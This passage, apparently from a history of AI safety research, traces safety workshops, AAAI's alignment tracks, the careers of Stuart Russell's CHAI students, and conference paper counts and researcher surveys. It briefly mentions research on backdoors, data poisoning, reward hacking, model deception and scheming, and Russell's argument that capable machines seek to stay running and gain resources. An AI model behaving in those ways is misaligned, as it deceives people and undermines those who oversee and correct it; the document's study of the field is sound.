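From 2019, people with a very different background ran a regular workshop series, SafeAI, at AAAI and a sister series, AISafety, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) lists eight organisers for 2020, none of them from Berkeley. They included Huáscar Espinoza of France's atomic energy commission, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the weapons and aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, and John McDermid of York, who had spent his career on safety-critical software. Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, and Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, came from the network of people worried about catastrophe.

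The first SafeAI workshop, in Honolulu, had 22 papers, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). A team from IBM Research won the best paper prize for work on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The invited speaker, Peter Eckersley, talked about value alignment. His subtitle, according to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, was "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The machines Russell proposes would still have a utility function, but they would be uncertain about it.

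SafeAI's list of topics mixed the traditions. It included the monitoring of systems in operation and legal liability, which any engineering workshop might cover. It also included corrigibility, which MIRI's researchers had brought to AAAI in 2015, and side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift, all terms from "Concrete Problems". The engineers had evidently read the newer safety literature, but they took more of their vocabulary from the outside organisations and company researchers than from work on assistance games.

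At the second AISafety workshop, held online in January 2021, Rachel Freedman presented two papers on learning what people want, one of them with Rohin Shah and Dragan. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* page lists 14 other papers, most of them about attacks on neural networks, testing them or measuring their uncertainty. Russell's circle was one of several groups that contributed.

Another workshop, *Safe Machine Learning*, took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019. Its organisers divided the subject into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme that researchers at the company DeepMind had published the year before. Specification means defining the system's purpose, so it includes Russell's worry about wrong objectives. The organisers also put fairness under specification, reasoning that a system can reproduce historical prejudice in its data.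 They hoped to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety, and to persuade others at the conference that good effects on society do "not come for free".

None of these workshops was much bigger than Steinhardt's. Those with a known count had between 11 and 29 papers, with no upward trend from 2015 to 2020. The number of papers per workshop is a poor measure of growth in the field, because a workshop has time for only a limited number in a day, but there were more workshops each year by 2019 than in 2015. Security researchers also started a separate conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, first held in February 2023.

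### AAAI's safety and alignment tracks

In 2023 AAAI gave safety its own track, with the same full review as the rest of the conference. The track's name has since changed twice, and its subject has changed considerably.

| Conference | Track | Chairs | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23 | Safe and Robust AI | Researchers at MIT, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon | Safe control, verification, measuring uncertainty |
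| AAAI-24 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | The same three, with others from Stanford and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras | As before, plus fairness, explanation and the faults of generative AI |
| AAAI-25 | AI Alignment | Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT, Bengio, and two researchers at the AI company Anthropic | Value alignment, oversight, interpretability, superintelligence |
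| AAAI-26 | AI Alignment | Hadfield-Menell, Sanneman, and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State | As before |
| AAAI-27 | AI Alignment | Hadfield-Menell and Mitchell Gordon, both of MIT | As before, plus AI that improves itself and the security of agents |

The first of these tracks is evidence against giving language models all the credit for the acceptance of safety research, because AAAI collected its papers in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It doesn't support giving Russell the credit either. In AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, the chairs warned of "catastrophic failures", by which they meant that current algorithms come with no guarantees and cope badly with uncertainty. They asked for work on formal methods and anomaly detection, which the AAAI panel would have welcomed in 2009. The SafeAI workshop ran at the same conference,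 so the engineers now had both a workshop and a track.

Language models visibly influenced the next two calls. For 2024, AAAI mentioned the "recent explosion of interest in generative AI systems" and added hallucination and leaks of private information to the topics. A year later AAAI announced the alignment track, which apparently replaced the older one, since the rules on submission limits still used the old track's initials. The chairs listed value alignment first and asked how to control systems that may surpass human intelligence.

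AAAI probably wanted an alignment track in 2024 because of ChatGPT. That doesn't explain why Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's former students, was a chair, or why he has remained one since. But AAAI would probably have had a similar track under the same name even if he had gone into another field, because AI companies had been using the word "alignment" for years by then, and two of the other chairs worked for one of those companies.

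The track's rules also limit what it can show about acceptance. According to AAAI (2025), reviewers judge whether a paper is relevant to alignment and engages with earlier work on it, and authors cannot transfer a paper between this track and the main one. Safety researchers who submit to it therefore don't have to meet the general reviewers' criteria. The chairs aim to put these questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", which implies that they are not yet on that level. Even so, alignment is now one of only three technical tracks at AAAI, while twelve years before AAAI-27 it had part of a one-day workshop.

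### The papers and authors in the alignment track

The track had 66 papers in its first year, according to the contents in AAAI (2025). Many concerned attacks on language models or training them on people's preferences. Russell co-wrote a paper that extends the off-switch model to cases where some participants can't see all the relevant information. Another paper concerned inverse reinforcement learning. Russell's former student Adam Gleave co-wrote two others, one on poisoned training data and one on attacks against Go programs, and neither depends on uncertain objectives. At least three papers were about verifying neural networks and would have suited the 2023 track.

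The number rose to 106 the following year, by a count of the titles in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026*. None of the titles mentions assistance games. A few of the papers seem to have little to do with safety, such as those on a benchmark for writing essays in Chinese, a system for diagnosing melanoma, and a measure of how realistic a 3D shape looks. The last of these has "alignment" in its name, evidently in another sense. The increase is also less impressive than it looks, because the number of papers under review for the main track nearly doubled in the same year, according to AAAI (2026).

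It is harder to tell whether the workshops helped anyone reach these larger programmes. Russell's group hardly needed them, since it published the assistance game paper in the main conference at NIPS in 2016, in the same week as the reliability workshop. The off-switch model went from AAAI's 2017 workshop to the main programme of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence later that year, but by then the group had already shown that it could get such work accepted by ordinary referees.

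Some workshop authors reappear in the alignment track. Conitzer spoke at the 2017 workshop about a paper on moral decision-making that he had written with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and others. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg, with others, also wrote a 2026 paper on what a machine should do when people's moral judgments keep changing. Shlomo Zilberstein, who had papers at SafeAI in 2019 and AISafety in 2020, co-wrote one on learning preferences in 2025. But Conitzer and Zilberstein were established professors who had published at the main conferences for years. The workshops let them try out a new subject, which is useful to a field, but they did not need the workshops to get into the main conferences.

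No one who wrote a paper for the 2015 workshop appears in the alignment track in either year. MIRI's researchers put corrigibility on the AAAI programme early, and the track's keywords have included it since 2025, but other people now write the papers. The organisers have stayed more involved. Hadfield-Menell went from the workshops to chairing the track. Walsh gave a talk on why the singularity may never happen, and nine years later he was one of three editors of the proceedings that contained the track's first papers (AAAI, 2025).

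## Doctoral students and faculty posts

MIRI's researchers presented corrigibility at AAAI in 2015, but MIRI does not award doctorates. Their ideas could only last in computer science departments if professors took them up. Professors decide which applicants to admit and what to teach, and they have a say in whom the department hires. Publishing a paper gives a researcher none of these powers, and if she changes subject, there may be nobody to continue the work.

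If a professor supervises 30 doctoral students over her career and one in ten becomes a professor, she has three successors, who can each train 30 more. A safety researcher at a company may do far more to change the products people use, but she usually can't admit doctoral students. If a subject's best graduates all join companies, universities have to keep recruiting its professors from other fields.

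### Where the Berkeley students went

Published totals of the students CHAI has trained differ, and many students had only a loose connection to the centre while other professors supervised them, so counting named people is safer. The first table lists eleven people whom Russell advised, alone or with colleagues, and who have left Berkeley for jobs. Most of the details come from CHAI's *Our People*.

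| Student | Advisers | Thesis or research subject | First known post, and latest if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Russell, Dragan, Abbeel | Machines uncertain about their objective | MIT, assistant professor |
| Rohin Shah | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Learning what users intend | Google DeepMind |
| Thanard Kurutach | Abbeel, Russell | Planning with learned models | Cruise (self-driving cars) |
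| Adam Gleave | Russell | Specifying rewards | FAR AI, chief executive |
| Daniel Filan | Russell | How trained models work inside | MATS |
| Sam Toyer | Russell | Inferring an owner's preferences | OpenAI |
| Scott Emmons | Russell | Theory and practice of alignment | Google DeepMind |
| Lawrence Chan | Dragan, Russell | Interpretability and oversight | Redwood Research, then METR |
| Micah Carroll | Dragan, Russell | AI that changes people's preferences | OpenAI |
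| Niklas Lauffer | Russell, Seshia | Safety where several agents interact | Google DeepMind |
| Hanlin Zhu | Russell, Jiao | Reasoning in language models | OpenAI |

FAR AI, MATS, Redwood Research and METR are nonprofits that do safety research, train safety researchers or test AI models. Carroll is on leave from his doctorate, according to MATS's *Micah Carroll*. Chan started work before finishing his doctorate.

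Ten more people did doctorates at Berkeley and had ties to CHAI. Their advisers were other professors, or CHAI does not name them.

| Student | Advisers | Thesis or research subject | First known post, and latest if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Shankar Sastry's laboratory | Robots that interact with people | Stanford, now associate professor |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Dragan and Griffiths, for work on assistance games | Safety of robots that learn | Waymo, then Princeton, assistant professor |
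| Andrea Bajcsy | Not named | Robots that learn from people's corrections | Carnegie Mellon, professor |
| Smitha Milli | Not named | Better objectives for recommender systems | Postdoc, then Meta |
| Dan Hendrycks | Not named | Robustness to unforeseen situations | Center for AI Safety, director |
| Vael Gates | Griffiths | Models of social cognition | Stanford postdoc, then FAR AI |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Not named | Machine ethics | Cornell Tech postdoc, then Hortus AI, chief executive |
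| Michael Dennis | Not named | Building environments to train agents | Google DeepMind |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Not named | Learning from existing data | Berkeley postdoc |
| Olivia Watkins | Abbeel, Darrell | Learning with human supervision | OpenAI |

Of the eleven people Russell advised, one is at a university, seven are at companies and three are at nonprofits. Of the other ten, four are at universities, four are at companies and two are at nonprofits. Dennis and Rashidinejad have both published with Russell and may belong in the first table. Even if they do, CHAI lists neither as a professor, so Hadfield-Menell would still be the only one of Russell's students from these years with a known faculty post.

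Some of the entries are old, so one or two people may have moved between categories. CHAI still lists Carroll, Lauffer and Zhu as current students, and it lists Kurutach at Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors stopped funding in 2024.

CHAI's students can be compared with the 2026 graduates of Berkeley's AI laboratory, which includes CHAI. BAIR (2026) introduced 37 of those graduates, including Lauffer and Zhu. Of the 21 who named a definite next job, 16 were going to companies and five to universities, two of them as faculty. Five of the 21 people in the two tables above are also at universities. The comparison is rough because some of CHAI's students graduated years earlier into a different job market, but it provides no evidence that they are more likely than others in the laboratory to stay in universities. The two groups differ more in nonprofit work, since five of CHAI's students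 work at nonprofits and none of the 21 graduates from 2026 was going to one.

### Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT

Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013 after a master's degree at MIT, where he worked with two roboticists. According to CHAI, his research then turned towards safety. His thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is the fullest statement of the beneficial AI agenda by one of Russell's students. It models the alignment problem with assistance games.

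The first part addresses Russell's 2014 warning that a machine will push to extremes whatever its objective leaves out. Suppose a city rewards a machine for shortening car journeys, and the objective leaves out pedestrians. Drivers and pedestrians need the same road space, so the machine keeps taking it from pedestrians to save drivers another second. Hadfield-Menell gave general mathematical conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses for the person the machine serves. His remedies were to keep revising the objective and to limit the machine's impact on whatever the objective leaves out.

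A later chapter describes a weakness of assistance games. A robot chooses repeatedly between several options on behalf of a person who does not yet know which one she likes best. The pair can learn fastest if she uses her instructions purely as a code, so that asking for option 3 might report how well option 1 turned out. But if the robot decodes her instructions differently, the result can be arbitrarily bad. The best solution in theory may therefore depend on a code that a real person and robot have never agreed on.

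MIT had offered Hadfield-Menell a post by July 2020. Russell (2020) wrote in *Progress Report* that CHAI knew of no earlier case in which a major university had hired someone after a job talk about the dangers of misalignment and the "new model" of AI. The "new model" was the assistance game and related work, which Hadfield-Menell had developed with his advisers, so few other candidates could have given a talk on it. Still, this is some of the best evidence for the insider argument, because a leading department outside Berkeley hired him after a talk about misalignment more than two years before ChatGPT, and so could not have been reacting to it.

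There are two reasons for caution. Hadfield-Menell had already been a master's student at MIT and had several papers at the main conferences, so his hosts could have admired the mathematics without sharing the worry. His thesis also acknowledges money from public agencies, including a National Science Foundation fellowship and support from DARPA and the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, and from private funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI. The public agencies evidently found the work acceptable, but the private network paid for some of it.

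Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. On his web page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he describes the group's work as alignment in systems with many agents, in teams of people and machines, and in society's oversight of machine learning, but doesn't mention assistance games. One of his doctoral students, Stephen Casper, previously worked with CHAI and focuses on interpretability, robustness and auditing, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*. Julian Yocum moved in the other direction, working with Hadfield-Menell at MIT before starting a doctorate at CHAI in 2024.

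Hadfield-Menell's post gave MIT a group that works on alignment, but the group's main subjects are now broader than the model he became known for. This is what one would expect if Russell helped make alignment respectable without determining what form the research took.

### Dorsa Sadigh and the roboticists

Sadigh started her doctorate in 2012 in the laboratory of Shankar Sastry, who works on control and robotics. Russell wrote that she connected with CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan, because she wanted to include people formally in her models. Stanford hired her in 2017, when CHAI was about a year old, so CHAI can have contributed little to her reputation by then.

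CHAI's 2020 progress report counted 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 as directly related to its goals. CHAI defined those goals broadly, since one of its examples is about reducing congestion on roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars. Other examples are closer to Russell's programme. In one paper, Sadigh and colleagues inferred what a person wants from both demonstrations of a task and choices between alternatives, because a robot can learn more from the two together than from either alone. In another, they replaced the usual assumption that people choose rationally with a model from behavioural economics of how people respond to risk. In user studies, this model was better at predicting people's poor decisions, and robots using it worked with people more safely and efficiently.

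The progress report fairly described much of this as research in "assistance-game-like settings", since a robot has to infer what a person wants and act on it, but the two need not be solving the full game together. Sadigh is now an associate professor. Stanford ILIAD's *People* describes her work as designing algorithms for AI agents that interact safely and reliably with others, including people. Her students' subjects include human skill learning, robotic manipulation and collaboration between people and AI, and a reader who didn't know about CHAI would probably think of the lab as a good robotics group.

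Erdem Bıyık completed his doctorate in Sadigh's group in 2022, spent a year at CHAI as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and then became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. He studies how robots can actively learn from people's feedback, so this line of work has reached a third university, though more through Sadigh and Dragan than through Russell.

Fisac offers better evidence of Russell's influence. He had been at Berkeley since 2013 and became interested in CHAI's mission when he attended Russell's 2016 course. He then led a paper on assistance games in which the person acts to teach the robot and the robot assumes that she is teaching. Earlier methods had treated both as perfectly rational and able to coordinate in advance. Still, by CHAI's count, only 12 of his 21 papers since July 2016 were on its subjects, and most of the rest concerned more classical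 kinds of safety. CHAI (2020) described his research as combining safety analysis from control theory with machine learning, so that robots can reason about their own safety even though their models are fallible.

Sadigh, Fisac and Bajcsy all work on robots, and engineering departments have long hired people to work on preventing robot collisions. Their appointments therefore also fit the view that universities accepted a kind of safety research they already favored. According to the CMU Intent Lab, Bajcsy's first doctoral graduates include Ravi Pandya, who went to the self-driving company Nuro.

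### Safety faculty who trained elsewhere

Jacob Steinhardt, who was not one of Russell's students, also won a faculty post with safety research. He did his doctorate at Stanford, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and started the reliability workshops. By September 2020 he was on the Berkeley faculty, and he is now an associate professor of statistics and computer science. He studies robustness, how to infer complicated human values from data, how to prevent systems from exploiting errors in their rewards, and how to supervise systems too large for any one person to understand.

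Steinhardt now has doctoral students of his own. One of them, Alexander Pan, finished a thesis in 2026, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, about language models that act in the world and pursue goals their operators did not intend. The same year Zhu, whom Russell co-advised, finished a thesis on improving the reasoning of language models, according to *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026). Judging by the titles, Pan's thesis is closer to Russell's original worry than Zhu's is.

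Steinhardt is an imperfect comparison because he is a CHAI affiliate and Berkeley hired him while Russell was a senior professor there. But he trained and wrote his best-known early paper elsewhere, and he would probably have become a professor working on reliable machine learning even if CHAI had never opened.

David Krueger trained in Montreal, became an assistant professor at Cambridge and has since returned to the University of Montreal at the same rank. He is unusually open about trying to prevent human extinction. CSER described his work at Cambridge as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research, advocacy and outreach. At least two universities have thus employed a researcher who openly states this aim, and neither needed Russell's textbook co-authorship or mathematics to persuade it.

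Even Krueger had links with Berkeley before his first faculty post. In 2020 he and Andrew Critch, who was then at CHAI, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examined how technical research might reduce existential risks. By then the field was so small and closely connected that it is hard to find a safety professor who had no ties to CHAI or its funders.

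Professors who turned to safety after 2022 are more independent. Bengio, the obvious example, already had tenure, students and an institute, so he could change direction without asking a hiring committee to take a chance on him. Such changes may be the quickest way for a subject to gain professors, because an established professor can offer a student a safety project next term, while a department needs several years to train and hire a new one.

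Younger faculty are also coming to safety research through language models. Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at Toronto, studies causal reasoning in language models and the safety of interactions among several models. She is a CHAI affiliate, though she has spent much of her career in natural language processing. A department that hires someone like her gains a specialist in language models, whether or not it accepts Russell's argument.

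### The pull of company jobs

Of the 11 people in the two tables who work at companies, eight are at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some clearly work on safety. Shah is on Google DeepMind's technical safety team, Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team, and Carroll studies deception and oversight at OpenAI. Others may not, even though Russell advised them. Zhu's research is on making language models reason better, which companies want whether or not it improves safety, and Kurutach went to work on self-driving cars.

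The companies offer high pay, large amounts of computing power and early access to the most advanced models. Early access probably matters most to someone like Carroll, because a university researcher who wants to test whether a new model deceives people usually has to wait for its release.

Industry also draws doctoral graduates from AI laboratories that have no special interest in safety. Stanford's IRIS Lab, a robotics and machine learning group, lists its doctoral alumni on *Lab Members*, and the first ten all joined or founded companies. The careers of Russell's students therefore do not show that universities rejected safety research. Many of them could probably have had academic careers but preferred not to.

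Supervisors leave too, which is a greater loss to a university. In early 2024 Dragan took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She had co-chaired Hadfield-Menell's thesis committee and advised Shah, Chan and Carroll, so she was nearly as important as Russell in training students for the beneficial AI agenda. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes alignment as one of her Berkeley laboratory's core problems, for both language models and robots.

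Dragan kept her ties with the university. *Ph.D. Dissertations* lists her as co-adviser of Jessy Lin, whose 2026 thesis was on collaborative language agents. But a professor with a demanding job at a company presumably has less time for new students. Her move also shows how much the companies came to value her kind of expertise, which may encourage applicants even though the move takes away a supervisor.

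Moves to industry are not always permanent. Abbeel was a Berkeley professor while he worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, and he remained one afterwards. Fisac spent a year at Waymo before starting at Princeton, and Jakob Foerster, another CHAI affiliate, went from Facebook's AI laboratory to a faculty career. Some of the students now at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also return to universities to teach.

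### Students who had already chosen safety

Even a long list of professors from CHAI would not by itself show that Russell had caused anything. Five students who are already determined to work on safety might come to Berkeley and go on to do so. If four of them would have done the same at Stanford or Oxford, a count of Berkeley's graduates would include all five, but Berkeley would have added only one safety researcher to the field.

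There is good evidence that CHAI attracted such people. In 2020 Russell reported that Berkeley's AI admissions committee was seeing more and more applicants who named the centre. A record six new doctoral students joined that autumn to study with him and Dragan. Filan had already published on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals. Rachel Freedman, who started in 2019, had co-founded an existential risk discussion group at Oxford that met at Bostrom's institute. Gleave held an Open Philanthropy fellowship during his doctorate. The network of outside organisations may deserve as much credit as Russell for students like these.

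Shah started his doctorate in 2014, on programming languages, and moved to CHAI in 2017 after he became convinced that building safe AI was important, so CHAI's training was not what changed his mind. But without CHAI, he might have had to either leave academia to work on safety or finish a thesis on a subject he no longer thought mattered most.

The selection problem is much smaller for students who arrived before Russell's campaign. Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012, and Hadfield-Menell and Fisac began theirs in 2013. None of them can have chosen Berkeley because of CHAI, which did not exist yet. All three became professors, and Hadfield-Menell and Fisac changed what they worked on after encountering Russell's ideas at Berkeley. According to the 2020 progress report, CHAI's courses also drew in other students, including Milli. These few cases are better evidence of Russell's influence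 than the longer list of people who came later.

Students also influenced each other. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Hadfield-Menell, recalled that their long conversations in the first years of the doctorate had helped shape Filan's view of research on existential risk. Students who arrive already worried can still learn which problems are worth working on, and Filan would have had fewer such conversations in a department where nobody else was interested.

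One way to measure CHAI's effect would be to compare applicants it narrowly admitted with similar ones it narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group were working on safety ten years later. The groups would be small, but the comparison would separate what students learned at Berkeley from the interests and abilities they already had. It could also show whether CHAI had kept people in universities who would otherwise have gone straight to a company or nonprofit.

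Assistance games still interest some researchers at Berkeley. Three of the 20 doctoral students on CHAI's list mention them among their interests, and one of these, Cassidy Laidlaw, works on methods for solving them at a larger scale. Russell continues to publish on the off-switch model, but his dblp page (*Stuart Russell 0001*) also lists a 2025 paper with Steinhardt and a CHAI student, Jiahai Feng, on using a language model's internal states to read how it represents the world.

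## Counts of papers and surveys of researchers

The doctoral students connected with CHAI would be a tiny part of the field even if all of them had become professors. Counts of safety papers at the main conferences and surveys of AI researchers cover many more people. Most of the papers came after ChatGPT's release, but the largest change of opinion in the surveys came before it.

### Safety papers at three conferences

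In 2026 a team classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. The team used a language model to sort the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covered work on advanced models and misalignment. The others were ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a mixed class for truthfulness, reliability and explanation. The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning about each paper, so readers can check any classification.

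| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Silva and Oduro counted papers at ten conferences and found almost the same share for 2025, 6.4%, but this agreement is expected because the two counts use very similar definitions of safety.

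Safety research's share of papers was already growing before ChatGPT and nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022, as people who credit Russell or the funders would expect. But this was a rise from 9 papers a year to 48, and a handful of active research groups could have written most of them. The 2023 figure includes both ICLR papers submitted before ChatGPT's release and NeurIPS papers submitted some months after it. By the time researchers submitted their 2024 papers, they had all seen ChatGPT, and the share rose from 1.5% to 4.2% in that one year.

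From 2019 to 2022 the share grew by about 42% a year. At that rate it would have reached 3.9% in 2026, less than half the actual figure. But the starting point is only nine papers, and measuring from 2020 instead lowers the growth rate to 16% a year and the projected share to 1.8%. By this rough calculation, between half and four-fifths of the safety papers in 2026 are more than the earlier trend would have produced. Language models need not account for all of these, since private spending on safety also rose in those years.

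The count has two weaknesses that matter for the dispute about Russell. It starts three years after CHAI opened, so it can't show whether safety papers became more common soon after 2016. Also, a model that classifies papers in 2026 may recognise today's safety vocabulary more easily than the wording of 2019, which would make the early figures too low and exaggerate the jump after ChatGPT.

The count also omits workshop papers, preprints, blog posts and everything the conferences rejected, which together make up a large part of safety research. These omissions would be a serious fault in a measure of how much safety research exists, but they matter less in a measure of academic acceptance, because main-track papers have passed ordinary peer review.

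### What the papers were about

The team divided the safety papers into 17 subjects. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, or 28%. Training models to behave as people want is next with 457, followed by robustness to hostile inputs with 298 and red-teaming with 286. These four subjects make up nearly three-quarters of the total. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on methods for controlling a model that may be untrustworthy, and three on biological risk.

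Robustness to hostile inputs was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. So in the years when Russell's influence should be easiest to see, the main conferences mostly accepted safety research that grew out of ordinary machine learning. This supports the view that universities accepted a narrower kind of safety, at least for the period before ChatGPT.

Interpretability is harder to assign to any of the four views. Some researchers study the inside of a language model because they fear it may deceive people, while others want to know how it works. The team's classification adds to the difficulty because it puts explanation in the same class as reliability. A paper on why an image classifier made a decision would therefore probably not count as safety, while a similar paper on a language model might.

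The 17 subjects do not include assistance games or inverse reinforcement learning. Theoretical work on assistance games would fit best under agent foundations, which has 27 papers, or multi-agent safety, which has 45. Even if all 72 were about assistance games, which is very unlikely, they would make up 3% of the safety papers. More practical work could be under scalable oversight, which has 164 papers, or alignment training.

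The number of safety papers that reflect Russell's agenda depends on how strictly one defines it. In alignment training, a model now usually learns what people want from their judgments, instead of being given an objective written by hand. If that is enough, up to a fifth of the safety papers have something in common with his proposal. If the machine must also remain uncertain about the objective and act on that uncertainty, the number is probably very small, because such training rarely preserves it.

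### Papers with no visible tie to a safety organisation

The funders' defenders would expect these papers to come from researchers who had trained or worked at the outside organisations or relied on their grants. To check this, the team searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then separated real affiliations and acknowledgements from passing mentions.

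In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to something on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one. Papers with no tracked tie made up 800 of the 945-paper increase between those years, or about 85%.

The team could not retrieve another 45 papers from 2026, mostly because their titles had changed. If all 45 had a tie, the 85% figure would fall to 81%. The team also thinks it missed about a tenth of affiliations. Correcting for that raises the 150 to about 167 and lowers the 85% to about 83%.

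The team could miss a credit late in the acknowledgements, and it looked only for names on its list. The bigger problem is that many connections don't appear in a paper at all. A new professor may have spent a summer on a safety fellowship as a student, or have a supervisor who came into the field through the 2015 grants. Researchers also rarely acknowledge the textbooks they read as students. The 85% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of the growth that was independent of the older safety community.

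A tie to an organisation is also poor evidence that the organisation caused the paper to be written. The list includes AI companies, which had commercial reasons to study their own models. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When the team counted each paper only for the organisation that seemed to have led it, MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila (Bengio's institute in Montreal) with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The team admits it was lenient when it assigned papers to Mila.

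Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder. The Long-Term Future Fund came next with ten, and the Future of Life Institute had eight. Even so, 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. Open Philanthropy could still have been very important if its early grants made the subject respectable for people who never needed its money, but supporters who claim this are relying on much the same argument as Russell's.

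Citations would be a better guide to influence than acknowledgements. If most of the 804 papers from 2026 without a tie cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" or the assistance game paper, it would be hard to argue that their authors found the subject on their own. If they mainly cited recent papers on jailbreaking language models, the case for ChatGPT's influence would be stronger. The team suggested studying citations as a next step.

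### The Observatory's broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts far more work as safety research. It includes any research that directly helps AI systems do their intended job in real use with "minimal adverse side effects". This covers work on noisy data, explanations and user training, as well as alignment and badly specified rewards. ETO excludes research agendas, so it would not count the 2015 agenda that Russell co-wrote.

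ETO's newest figures, which cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, imply that about 3% of AI research articles were about safety. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an author in the United States, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. It counts 459,932 AI articles with an author in China, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles worldwide.

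| Count, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety articles | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | 31,566 | 585 | 1.9% |
| ETO | About 1.84 million | About 56,000 | About 3% |

ETO found nearly a hundred times as many safety articles, but safety's share is less than twice as large. ETO's looser definition of safety raises the share, while the large amount of applied research in its database lowers it. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, for example, reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, most of which are presumably not about safety. These two differences partly cancel out, so neither percentage should be treated as the true size of the field.

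ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that, under this broad definition, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The prominent research clusters ETO identified included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data, none of which depended on Russell's argument. Researchers were also publishing much more about AI in general, and ETO put safety's share at only 2%. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported an especially large increase in safety articles in 2023, with the share still at about 2%.

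Changes in the data may partly explain the rise from 2% to 3% since then. ETO has revised its database and improved its records of where authors work. Over three editions, the proportion of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30% and then to 21%. Each edition covers six years and shares five of them with the one before, so a real change in who does the research could hardly have caused such a fast drop.

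ETO's method may also exaggerate growth. Its staff trained the classifier by combining many rules of thumb for recognising safety articles, and they mention year of publication as one type of clue. If the classifier learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it will identify more of them in recent years even if researchers are not writing more.

Berkeley ranks only sixth in ETO's figures, with 412 safety articles, behind Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT and Stanford. Growth was much faster in countries where CHAI and its funders had less of a presence. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. India must have started from a very low base, and AI research in general was growing faster in both countries than in the United States. Still, robustness and fairness research evidently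 spread without much help from Berkeley.

### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed the opinions of researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly the same questions each time.

AI Impacts began one set of questions with a 2014 passage by Russell, whom it named, about machines that push to extremes whatever their objective leaves out. Russell also warns that human values are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in operation and acquire resources because that helps it finish its task. He compares the outcome, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," to the story of King Midas.

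Respondents then said whether the argument pointed to an important problem. They also said how valuable it was to work on the problem today and how hard it was, both compared with other problems in AI. The answers below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Opinion of the problem Russell describes | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not real, or not important | 18% | 14% |
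| Moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 40% | 30% |
| As valuable | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 27% | 31% |
| Harder than other problems | 57% | 57% |

By summer 2022, 58% of respondents thought the problem Russell had described was at least very important. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers rated it as more important, more urgent and harder than they had in 2016. The AAAI panel in 2009 had been much more skeptical.

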